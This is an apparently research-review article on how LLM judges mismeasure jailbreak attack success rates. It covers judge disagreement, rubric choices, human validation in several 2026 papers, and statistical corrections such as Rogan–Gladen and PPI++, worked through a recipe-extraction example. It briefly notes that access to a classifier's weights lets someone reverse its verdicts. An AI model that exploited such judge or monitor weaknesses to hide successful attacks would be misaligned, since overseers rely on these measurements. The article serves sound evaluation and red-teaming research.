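Across judges, the highest compliance rate for Qwen2.5 is about 25 times the lowest, while the highest non-refusal rate is only 1.6 times the lowest. This is because the three smallest judges mostly labelled compliant answers as evasive. Of the 152 responses that Gemini labelled compliant, Gemma 2 labelled 14 compliant, 137 evasive and one a refusal. Those 137 changes nearly eliminate the compliance rate but don't affect the non-refusal rate, which counts evasive answers as successes. A judge that is useless for measuring compliance can therefore still be tolerable for measuring non-refusal.

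The two Qwen models in Gao's study also missed most successes, although the rubric offered only yes or no, with no category for evasion. Small models can therefore have low sensitivity even without a four-way rubric. Leaving out the three smallest judges narrows the range for Qwen2.5 to between 12.2% and 24.8%. The top of that range is still twice the bottom, though most researchers would consider the remaining judges respectable.

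Randomness in the judge's verdicts is a minor concern by comparison. Bin Safi had Gemini judge each Qwen2.5 response three times, and the three verdicts disagreed for 12.1% of the responses. But the changes largely cancelled out, and the compliance rate ranged only from 16.6% to 17.0% across the three passes. Getting nearly the same success rate when a judge is rerun is therefore weak evidence that the rate is right.

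Comparisons between papers can also mislead when the papers use different judges. In the table, Qwen2.5 has a higher compliance rate than Gemma 3 under all eight judges. But if one paper tested Qwen2.5 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and another tested Gemma 3 with Claude Opus 5, they would report rates of 12.2% and 19.9%, and a reader would conclude that Qwen2.5 was much safer.

Even the ranking that all the judges agreed on may be wrong. Bin Safi's human annotators, working from samples, estimated a slightly higher compliance rate for Gemma 3 (28.2%) than for Qwen2.5 (27.1%). The judges may have missed more of Gemma's successes because a larger share of Gemma's were written like historical accounts, which the smaller judges often mistook for evasion. But the judges' ranking may still be right, since the 95% interval for Gemma runs from 18.8% to 40.8% and the humans used a different set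 of categories.

### Decisions about the rubric

Some of the variation comes from the rules for classifying responses rather than the choice of judge. While finishing the labels from Claude Opus 5, Bin Safi had to decide how to count answers to the opposite of the request. In the bakery's case, a user might ask for the secret recipe and get advice on how bakeries keep recipes secret. Counting such answers as evasions instead of refusals raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. This change and two other adjustments together raised the rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate hardly changed (21.8% to 22.0%).

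None of these rulings is obviously wrong, and a reader needs to know about them to compare the figure with anyone else's. Bin Safi recommends publishing both rates, the exact rubric, and the effect of any revision to it.

### A check that counts labels

A judge that almost never uses one of its labels may be unable to recognise that kind of response. Bin Safi proposes checking for this by printing how often the judge used each label, which is free and needs no human labels. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 180 of Gemma's responses evasive and none compliant. That is a good reason to read some of the 180, though it doesn't prove that the judge failed.

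A more formal rule can be used when several judges have labelled the same responses. It first excludes incompetent judges, meaning those that agree with a reference judge no more often than they would by always choosing the reference judge's most common label. Then, for each label, it takes the second-highest rate of use among the remaining judges and flags any judge that used the label at most a third as often.

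The rule compares judges with the second-heaviest user of a label because one careless judge could otherwise distort the standard. ALLaM, a small model, labelled 435 of the 900 Qwen2.5 responses "compliant". Comparing the other judges with ALLaM would have flagged Llama 3.3 70B, which used the label 110 times, because a third of ALLaM's count is 145. The revised rule flags the three smallest judges in the table for underusing "compliant" on both sets, and it flags none of the larger ones. It gave the same result on a third set of responses, for which Bin Safi had fixed the rule in advance.

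The check covers a label only if at least one judge gives it to 10% or more of the responses. On a fourth set, from a model that resisted more of the attacks, no judge labelled more than 8.6% of responses compliant, so the check produced no result. The small judges were failing there as well, recognising only two, five and ten of the 41 responses that the reference judge labelled compliant. The check is therefore least useful for robust models, where a developer most needs to know whether a low success rate is genuine.

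The label counts also can't show which judge is right. A judge that correctly applied a strict definition would look the same as one that overlooked harmful answers, and if every judge overlooked them, the rule would flag nothing.

### Human checks in individual papers

Many papers that report attack success rates include a small human check of the judge, often in an appendix, and usually present it as evidence that the judge is reliable. When the results of these checks are put into the equation, they often support a narrower conclusion.

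*Into the Gray Zone*, whose long academic-style answers are difficult to judge, includes a check on 20 requests. The overcounts of 25 and 15 points in that check concern GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the models under attack, not as judges. Three other models did the judging. These are the success rates that *Into the Gray Zone* gives:

| Model under attack | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude 4.6 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Humans |
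|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 95% | 85% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the overcount ranges from 10 to 25 points depending on the model under attack. This variation can arise without differential error, because a judge that labels almost everything successful will overcount most for the model with the most failed attacks. Humans found seven failed attacks among GPT-5's 20 responses and only two or three for each of the other three models. GPT-5.2 labelled at least five of GPT-5's seven successful, and all of those for the other models. If anything, its false-positive rate was lower on GPT-5, where the overcount was largest.

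Judge errors still had a large effect on the comparison between models. By the human labels, the attack success rate was 20 percentage points lower on GPT-5 than on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The gap was 10 points by GPT-5.2's labels and 5 points by the labels of each of the other two judges. The samples are tiny, so a single response changes a model's success rate by 5 points.

*Into the Gray Zone* describes the bias as consistent across judges and extracts the harmful claims from each answer before judging it. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, this step lowered the measured success rate against GPT-5 from 90% to 70%, close to the human judges' figure. The main results use this step, so the 25-point overcount doesn't apply to them directly. But the paper names DeepSeek-V3.2 as its judge, a model that the comparison with humans does not include.

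*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for its judge. Two people scored 100 responses with the same five-point rubric as the judge, and only a 5 counted as a success. The attack success rate was 47% by the judge's scores, and 42% and 45% by the two people's. The judge agreed with them on 95% and 96% of the responses.

The judge disagreed with the first person on five responses and counted five more successes, so all five disagreements must have been false positives by that person's labels. It disagreed with the second person on four responses and counted two more successes, so three of those disagreements must have been false positives and one a false negative. The judge's false-positive rate was about 9% by the first person's labels (5 of 58 failures) and 5% by the second's (3 of 55).

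Those are good results for single responses, but some of the paper's main results count a request as broken if any of up to ten attempts gets a 5. If each failed attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that never complied would still appear broken on about 40% of requests after ten attempts. The real figure is probably lower, because many failures in such a test would be plain refusals, which judges seldom mistake for successes, and because errors on the same request tend to cluster. Ma and colleagues note that their check describes individual responses and that they measure success over ten attempts separately, so the human labels don't show how accurate the ten-attempt rates are.

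In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) validated their judge, gpt-oss-20b, on more conversations than either of the other papers did. They drew 300 at random, discarded the malformed ones and had two doctoral students in cybersecurity label the remaining 279. Cohen's kappa between the students was 0.73, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Compared with the agreed labels, the judge had a false-positive rate of about 12% and missed about 15% of violations.

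Rahman and colleagues state that these error rates imply a margin of about ±2.5 points in the success rate. By the equation, the bias is

reported rate − true rate = 0.12 × (1 − true rate) − 0.15 × true rate = 0.12 − 0.27 × true rate.

The error in the reported success rate is zero when the true rate is about 44%, because false alarms and misses cancel. It stays within 2.5 points only for true rates between about 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 10%, the reported rate would be 19%, 9 points too high. At a true rate of 80%, it would be 70%, about 10 points too low. Rahman and colleagues report average success rates of 54% to 71% for attacks on protected models, so the error in the higher ones is probably more than 2.5 points.

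The error rates may not apply to those results. The students used three levels: no violation, violation and severe violation. For the validation, Rahman and colleagues merged the last two because people often disagree about what is severe. But their success rate counts only severe violations. They therefore measured how accurately the judge detects any violation, which is easier than deciding whether a violation is severe.

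They also say that the differences between attacks exceed the margin, but the margin can't establish that the attacks are ranked correctly. Judge errors that differ between attacks could change their order even if the average bias were zero, whereas a shared bias of any size would not. Their own attack averages 70.6% and the closest rival 67.2%, a gap of 3.4 points. If both attacks truly succeeded 80% of the time, the judge could produce that gap by missing about 4 percentage points more of the rival's successes. Ruling this out would require separate error rates for each attack. Even if the 279 conversations were divided evenly among the four attacks in the comparison, each would have only about 70, too few to detect a difference in sensitivity that small.

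## How to correct the rate and build a better judge

Researchers can correct an attack success rate calculated from a judge's labels if people have labelled some of the responses. The usual methods combine this small calibration set with a much larger set that has only judge labels. They differ in which errors they remove, how much uncertainty they leave, and whether the calibration set can come from a different model or attack.

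### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision and publishing the result beside the raw figure. In his comparison of four judges, HarmBench's classifier flagged 53% of the responses, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. The corrected rate is 0.53 × 0.835, or 44%, which is close to the 45% rate based on human labels.

Multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision removes false alarms but does not restore misses. The result is the share of responses that the judge correctly flagged, which equals the true success rate times the judge's sensitivity. HarmBench's classifier detects 97% of successes, so its corrected rate is only one percentage point too low. Qwen2.5 7B flagged 8% of the same responses with a precision of 94%, and its corrected rate is still 8%. Gao acknowledges that scaling by precision can't fix low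 sensitivity.

Researchers also have to estimate precision from the test they are correcting, because precision falls as successes become rarer. Suppose HarmBench's classifier kept its error rates on a model that only 5% of attacks jailbreak. It would report a success rate of 20%, and only about a quarter of the attacks it flagged would be successes. Multiplying 20% by the old precision of 83.5% would give 17%, more than three times the true rate.

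### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The equation that predicts the reported rate from the true rate also works backwards. Solving it for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

estimated true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

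The top line subtracts the false-positive rate, and the bottom line is the difference between the judge's flagging rates on successes and on failures. For HarmBench's classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.974 and a specificity of 0.84, a reported rate of 53% becomes

(0.53 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.974 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.37 / 0.814 = 45%.

The corrected rate matches the rate from the human labels only because both error rates come from the same responses. The calculation would return the human rate for any judge that did better than chance.

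A harder test is to apply the same error rates to new responses. Suppose the classifier reports 10% on another model:

(0.10 + 0.84 − 1) / 0.814 = −0.06 / 0.814 = −7%.

The reported 10% is below this judge's 16% false-alarm rate, so correcting it gives a negative success rate, which is impossible. If the 10% came from 200 attempts, it would be about 1.8 standard errors below 16%, allowing for uncertainty in both the reported rate and the specificity, and the gap could be due to chance. If it came from 2,000 attempts, the gap would be about 2.7 standard errors, and the judge's specificity on the new model is probably higher than 0.84.

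For example, the formula turns the MLCommons benchmark's reported rate of 18.65% into −42%, because the reported rate was too low to be consistent with its judge's measured error rates. Rounding such a result up to zero would make the models look perfectly robust and hide the evidence that the error rates do not apply.

### Whether error rates carry over

Anyone who applies a judge's old error rates to a new model assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attack succeeded. If this holds, the Rogan–Gladen estimator still works when the success rate changes, so one set of human labels could serve for many models.

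The assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks because short refusals are easier to recognise than long, evasive answers. If the new model mostly refuses in one sentence, the classifier's specificity might be 0.95, and correcting a reported rate of 10% would give about 5%.

A researcher can at least spot an impossible result, but a wrong specificity can also produce a plausible one. Suppose the classifier's rate for a third model is 20%. The corrected rate is 5% with a specificity of 0.84 and 11% with a specificity of 0.90, and the researcher can't tell from these figures alone which is right.

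The formula can also fail when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. If a check has a sensitivity of zero and never raises a false alarm, the formula becomes 0/0, and any true rate would fit the result. When a jailbreak judge flags no responses, someone needs to read some of them before calling the model robust.

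### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimated true rate = human rate on the calibration set + (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the calibration set).

Suppose the bakery now guards 2,000 recipes, and a tester tries to extract each one once. The judge labels all 2,000 responses, and people label a random 200 of them:

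| | People: leaked | People: not leaked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: leaked** | 39 | 26 | 65 |
| **Judge: not leaked** | 1 | 134 | 135 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

People find leaks in 20% of the calibration set, and the judge flags 32.5% of it. The judge flags 540 of the other 1,800 responses, or 30%. The calibration set seems to contain slightly more leaks than the rest, so PPI lowers the human figure by 2.5 points, the difference between the judge's two rates: 20% + (30% − 32.5%) = 17.5%.

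Standard PPI subtracts the full 2.5-point difference, even though this judge raises many false alarms. A refinement called PPI++ first multiplies the difference by a weight, λ, which is larger when the judge's labels track the human labels more closely. Here the best weight is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 20% − 0.53 × 2.5% = 18.7%.

For yes-or-no labels, there is another way to reach this figure:

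estimated true rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss share.

The miss share is the proportion of unflagged responses that are really successes, here 1 in 135. The judge flagged 605 of the 2,000 responses, so the estimate is 0.3025 × 0.60 + 0.6975 × 0.0074 = 18.7%. The first term is Gao's precision scaling, and the second adds the misses that this scaling leaves out.

The methods give similar estimates but different margins of error:

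| Method | Estimated leak rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 30.3% | ±2.0 |
| Human labels alone | 20.0% | ±5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 16.9% | ±6.5 |
| PPI | 17.5% | ±5.2 |
| PPI++ | 18.7% | ±4.0 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest margin, but around the wrong number. Rogan–Gladen gives a wider margin than the 200 human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the 20% leak rate measured directly from them. PPI++ does best, but its gain is modest. The judge's labels on the other 1,800 responses narrow the margin about as much as 160 more human labels would.

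### How wide the intervals are in practice

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the order of the three corrections in this example holds in general. With large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats chance, and the best-tuned PPI++ has the smallest variance possible from the same yes-or-no labels. The proof assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the responses under study, so it does not apply to error rates measured on another model's responses.

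They also ran simulations in which they chose the true rate and the judge's error rates. Each run had 2,000 artificial responses, with human labels on about 20, 100 or 200 of them. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than standard PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. With only about 20 human labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased.

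Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on real preference labels from Chatbot Arena. They took three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair, and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 predict the votes. They gave the methods a random tenth of the human votes and repeated the split 1,000 times. PPI++ intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide on average and contained the true rate about as often as they should. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out very little of the possible range from 0% to 100%.

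These judges were poor: their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. About 45 human votes alone would give a 90% interval roughly 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have added little or no precision. A jailbreak judge with lower error rates would help more.

### One calibration set for several models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the reuse of one model's calibration set to correct another's score. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so a smaller J magnifies any mistake in the borrowed error rates. If the assumed specificity is 3 points off, the corrected rate for a robust model will be wrong by about 4 points when J is 0.8 and by 10 points when J is 0.3.

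Switching to PPI++ does not avoid this problem. With a calibration set from another model, PPI++ removes the bias only if its weight λ equals 1/J, and Fiedler shows that the method then becomes Rogan–Gladen. With a calibration set from the right model, λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels.

Fiedler simulated a comparison between two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. The judge's J was 0.3 for the first model. As J for the second model rose, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction became more biased, and at 0.6 it was worse than no correction. PPI++ with separate calibration sets stayed fairly stable.

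The same failure occurred with real answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with an answer key, so the true difference is known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral Large, acting as the judge, produced these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
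| Rogan–Gladen, separate sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much larger, and its entire interval put the wrong model ahead. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap between them, and its interval also missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model before comparing them. In biology, this would have given a clear warning, since J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. But the check can pass when the comparison is wrong. In mathematics, J was 0.40 and 0.52, close enough for chance to explain the difference, and the models were almost exactly tied. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

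These tests measured accuracy with two small models, and nobody appears to have repeated them with jailbreak labels. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks, though, and a judge's error rates probably vary at least as much between jailbreak attacks as between two models answering biology questions. A researcher who compares several models should therefore plan to collect human labels for each one.

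### Error rates known only within bounds

The Rogan–Gladen formula takes single values for sensitivity and specificity, but a small calibration set only narrows each to a range. In the bakery test, estimates from the 200 human labels range from about 13% to 20% for the false-positive rate and from about 91% to 99% for sensitivity. These are 75% credible intervals, which should contain the true value three times in four. Putting the extremes into the formula with the judge's 30% gives a leak rate between 13% and 22%.

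*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such ranges to reduce random variation in the estimate, though this introduces a small bias. The method searches for the combination of true rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that makes all the human and judge labels most probable, considering only error rates within the bounds.

In simulations, the method matched or beat PPI++. Shen and colleagues also tested it on two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of safe and unsafe chatbot responses. The second is closer to jailbreak measurement because the judge had to decide whether each response was unsafe. The method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or a typical error by about 5%. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence, with separate bounds for each group, cut it by up to about 30%, or a typical error by about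 16%. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce.

The bounds in these tests came from the same human labels as the estimate, so they added no new information about the judge. Bounds from an older test could add information, but they could also be wrong. Shen and colleagues show that if a researcher fixes the error rates at the wrong values, the resulting bias remains no matter how many responses the judge labels. When successful jailbreaks are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. At a true success rate of 5%, a one-percentage-point error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the estimate 19 times as much as the same error in the assumed sensitivity.

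### Drawing the calibration set

The safest calibration set is a random sample of the responses used to calculate the uncorrected success rate. A set from an older benchmark may contain different attacks, responses from weaker models, or fewer plain refusals.

The sample has to include responses that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Checking only flagged responses measures the judge's precision but not how many successful jailbreaks it misses. When flags are rare, it makes sense to sample flagged responses more heavily, as long as the calculation corrects for the different sampling rates. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 2,000 responses. People check all 100 and a random 100 of the other 1,900, and find 60 successful jailbreaks in the first group and 2 in the second. Calculated from the raw counts, the judge's sensitivity is 60 of 62, or 97%. But each unflagged response in the sample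 stands for 19, so the 2 misses represent about 38, and the judge's sensitivity is closer to 60 of 98, or 61%.

The estimated success rate is 98 in 2,000, or 4.9%, but it depends heavily on two responses. The 95% interval for the share of misses in the unflagged group is about 0.6% to 7%, which puts the success rate between 3.5% and 9.7%. The flagged responses have already been checked, so the next human labels should all go to unflagged responses to narrow this range.

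*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system built on the same principle, which Pinterest uses every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. The system samples risky or popular items more often, then weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. Dobi's team draws the items for human checking by the same method, because error rates on a convenient set of examples may not match those on the content users see.

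Dobi and colleagues start correcting for label errors when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, researchers using a jailbreak judge with a 5% false-positive rate should correct any reported success rate of 50% or less.

A study that compares models or attacks needs a separate sample for each one. *AI Security Leaderboard* drew most of its 600 validation examples to cover each judge verdict, model and area of harm, and gives error rates by model and by area. Four models, five areas and two verdicts make 40 combinations, with at most 15 examples each on average, so the error rate for any single combination would be very uncertain.

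*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how imprecise a correction can be when it relies on few labelled responses. Crayton asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then pressed them with different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 11.3 points higher after a prompt that insisted the thing existed than after a neutral one. The gap was 7.0 points using the reference labels. A Rogan–Gladen correction based on 48 labelled responses per prompt gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

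Crayton estimates that detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 20% and 30% would take about 292 failed cases per condition. He therefore prefers labelling the same cases under both conditions and comparing the reference labels directly. His reference labels came from language models rather than people. They can show how much the scorer and those models disagree, but not which was right.

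He also kept a sample of difficult cases separate from a balanced sample. The scorer's F1 score was 0.67 on the difficult cases and 0.92 on the balanced sample. Difficult cases are useful for finding a judge's weaknesses, but using them to correct a success rate would exaggerate the judge's errors.

The raters who label the sample should not see the judge's verdict or the name of the model or attack, including any names in the response text. They may still guess the attack, because some attacks leave recognisable traces in the answer, such as a fictional setting.

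Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge whose scores also select responses or decide success for a whole request needs checking in that role. Knowing how often it mislabels single responses is therefore not enough to correct a success rate per request. People could read all the flagged responses for a random sample of requests, decide whether each request truly succeeded, and then read some responses to requests with no flags.

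### Designing a better judge

A more accurate judge reduces the need for correction. Mu's comparison of six judges suggests that asking a judge for several smaller decisions works better than asking for one verdict. The StrongREJECT rubric, which separates refusal from the quality of the answer, came second on both sets of human labels, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%.

JADES, which came first on both, breaks the request into weighted sub-questions. It finds the sentences relevant to each one, scores each partial answer on a five-level scale, and combines the scores. Suppose it divided the gingerbread recipe request into the ingredients (weight 0.3), the quantities (0.4) and the method (0.3). A reply that gave all the ingredients, no quantities and half the method would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45. JADES counts anything from 0.25 to 0.75 as a partial success. A reader who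 thinks a recipe is useless without quantities can see which weight to change.

Mu's results don't prove that decomposition caused the improvement, because the judges also used different definitions of success. Listing several criteria in a prompt isn't enough to make a judge accurate. JailbreakRadar's judge uses three criteria but was among the less accurate judges. Decomposition also can't detect false answers unless some step checks the facts.

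A rubric needs a category for every kind of failure that matters. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or order confirmations, but its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge recorded 113 of these faults under brand voice. This didn't affect the automated check, which never used the judge's scores. A jailbreak rubric without a label for "refuses, then complies" could similarly lose information if the judge records those responses under another label.

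Another option is to train a classifier for the task. HarmBench's classifier came third in Mu's comparison, and Gao recommends a dedicated classifier over a general model, although he tested only small general models. He also found that someone with access to the classifier's weights could make it reverse correct verdicts. A trained classifier applies the definition used in its training labels, so it suits only studies that use the same definition.

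Running a judge several times or polling a jury of different judges reduces random errors but not shared ones. Both methods may be more useful for choosing which responses humans should label. Shen and colleagues collected more human labels for groups of responses where the verdicts were less certain, and disagreement within a jury could help identify such responses. Humans still have to label some responses on which the jury is unanimous, because the judges can all make the same error.

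Researchers need to measure a judge's error rates again whenever they change it. If the responses and the definition of a successful jailbreak stay the same, they can reuse the old human labels and only have to run the new judge on those responses. If they repeatedly adjust the judge's prompt to improve its score on those labels, they need a fresh set of labeled responses to measure the final error rates, or the judge will look better than it is.

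### A reporting example

Fiedler asks researchers to state whether a rate is corrected, how they drew the calibration set, what the judge's error rates were and what the interval covers. The bakery could report its test like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | The response gives the recipe's real ingredients and quantities; partial recipes do not count |
| Test | 2,000 recipes, one named attack, one attempt per recipe |
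| Judge | Model name and dated version, temperature 0, one run per response, full prompt in the appendix |
| Reference labels | Majority vote of three people on 200 responses, drawn at random; the raters could not see the judge's labels |
| Sensitivity | 97.5% (39 of 40; 95% interval 87% to 99.6%) |
| Specificity | 83.8% (134 of 160; 95% interval 77% to 89%) |
| Uncorrected success rate | 30.3% (605 of 2,000) |
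| Corrected success rate | 18.7% by PPI++ (95% interval 14.6% to 22.7%) |
| Scope | This chatbot, attack and judge version only |

The interval accounts for chance in which responses were included in the test and calibration sets, but not for mistakes that the three raters shared. The bakery should therefore also report how often the raters agreed and whether anyone checked the leaked recipes against the originals. The 600 human labels would cost about $1,100 at the $1.84 per label that Souly and colleagues paid.

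If the bakery later tests a second chatbot, it will need another 200 labelled responses. With a margin of 4 points on each rate, the margin on the difference would be about 6 points, so the bakery could not tell a leak rate of 18.7% from one of 15%.
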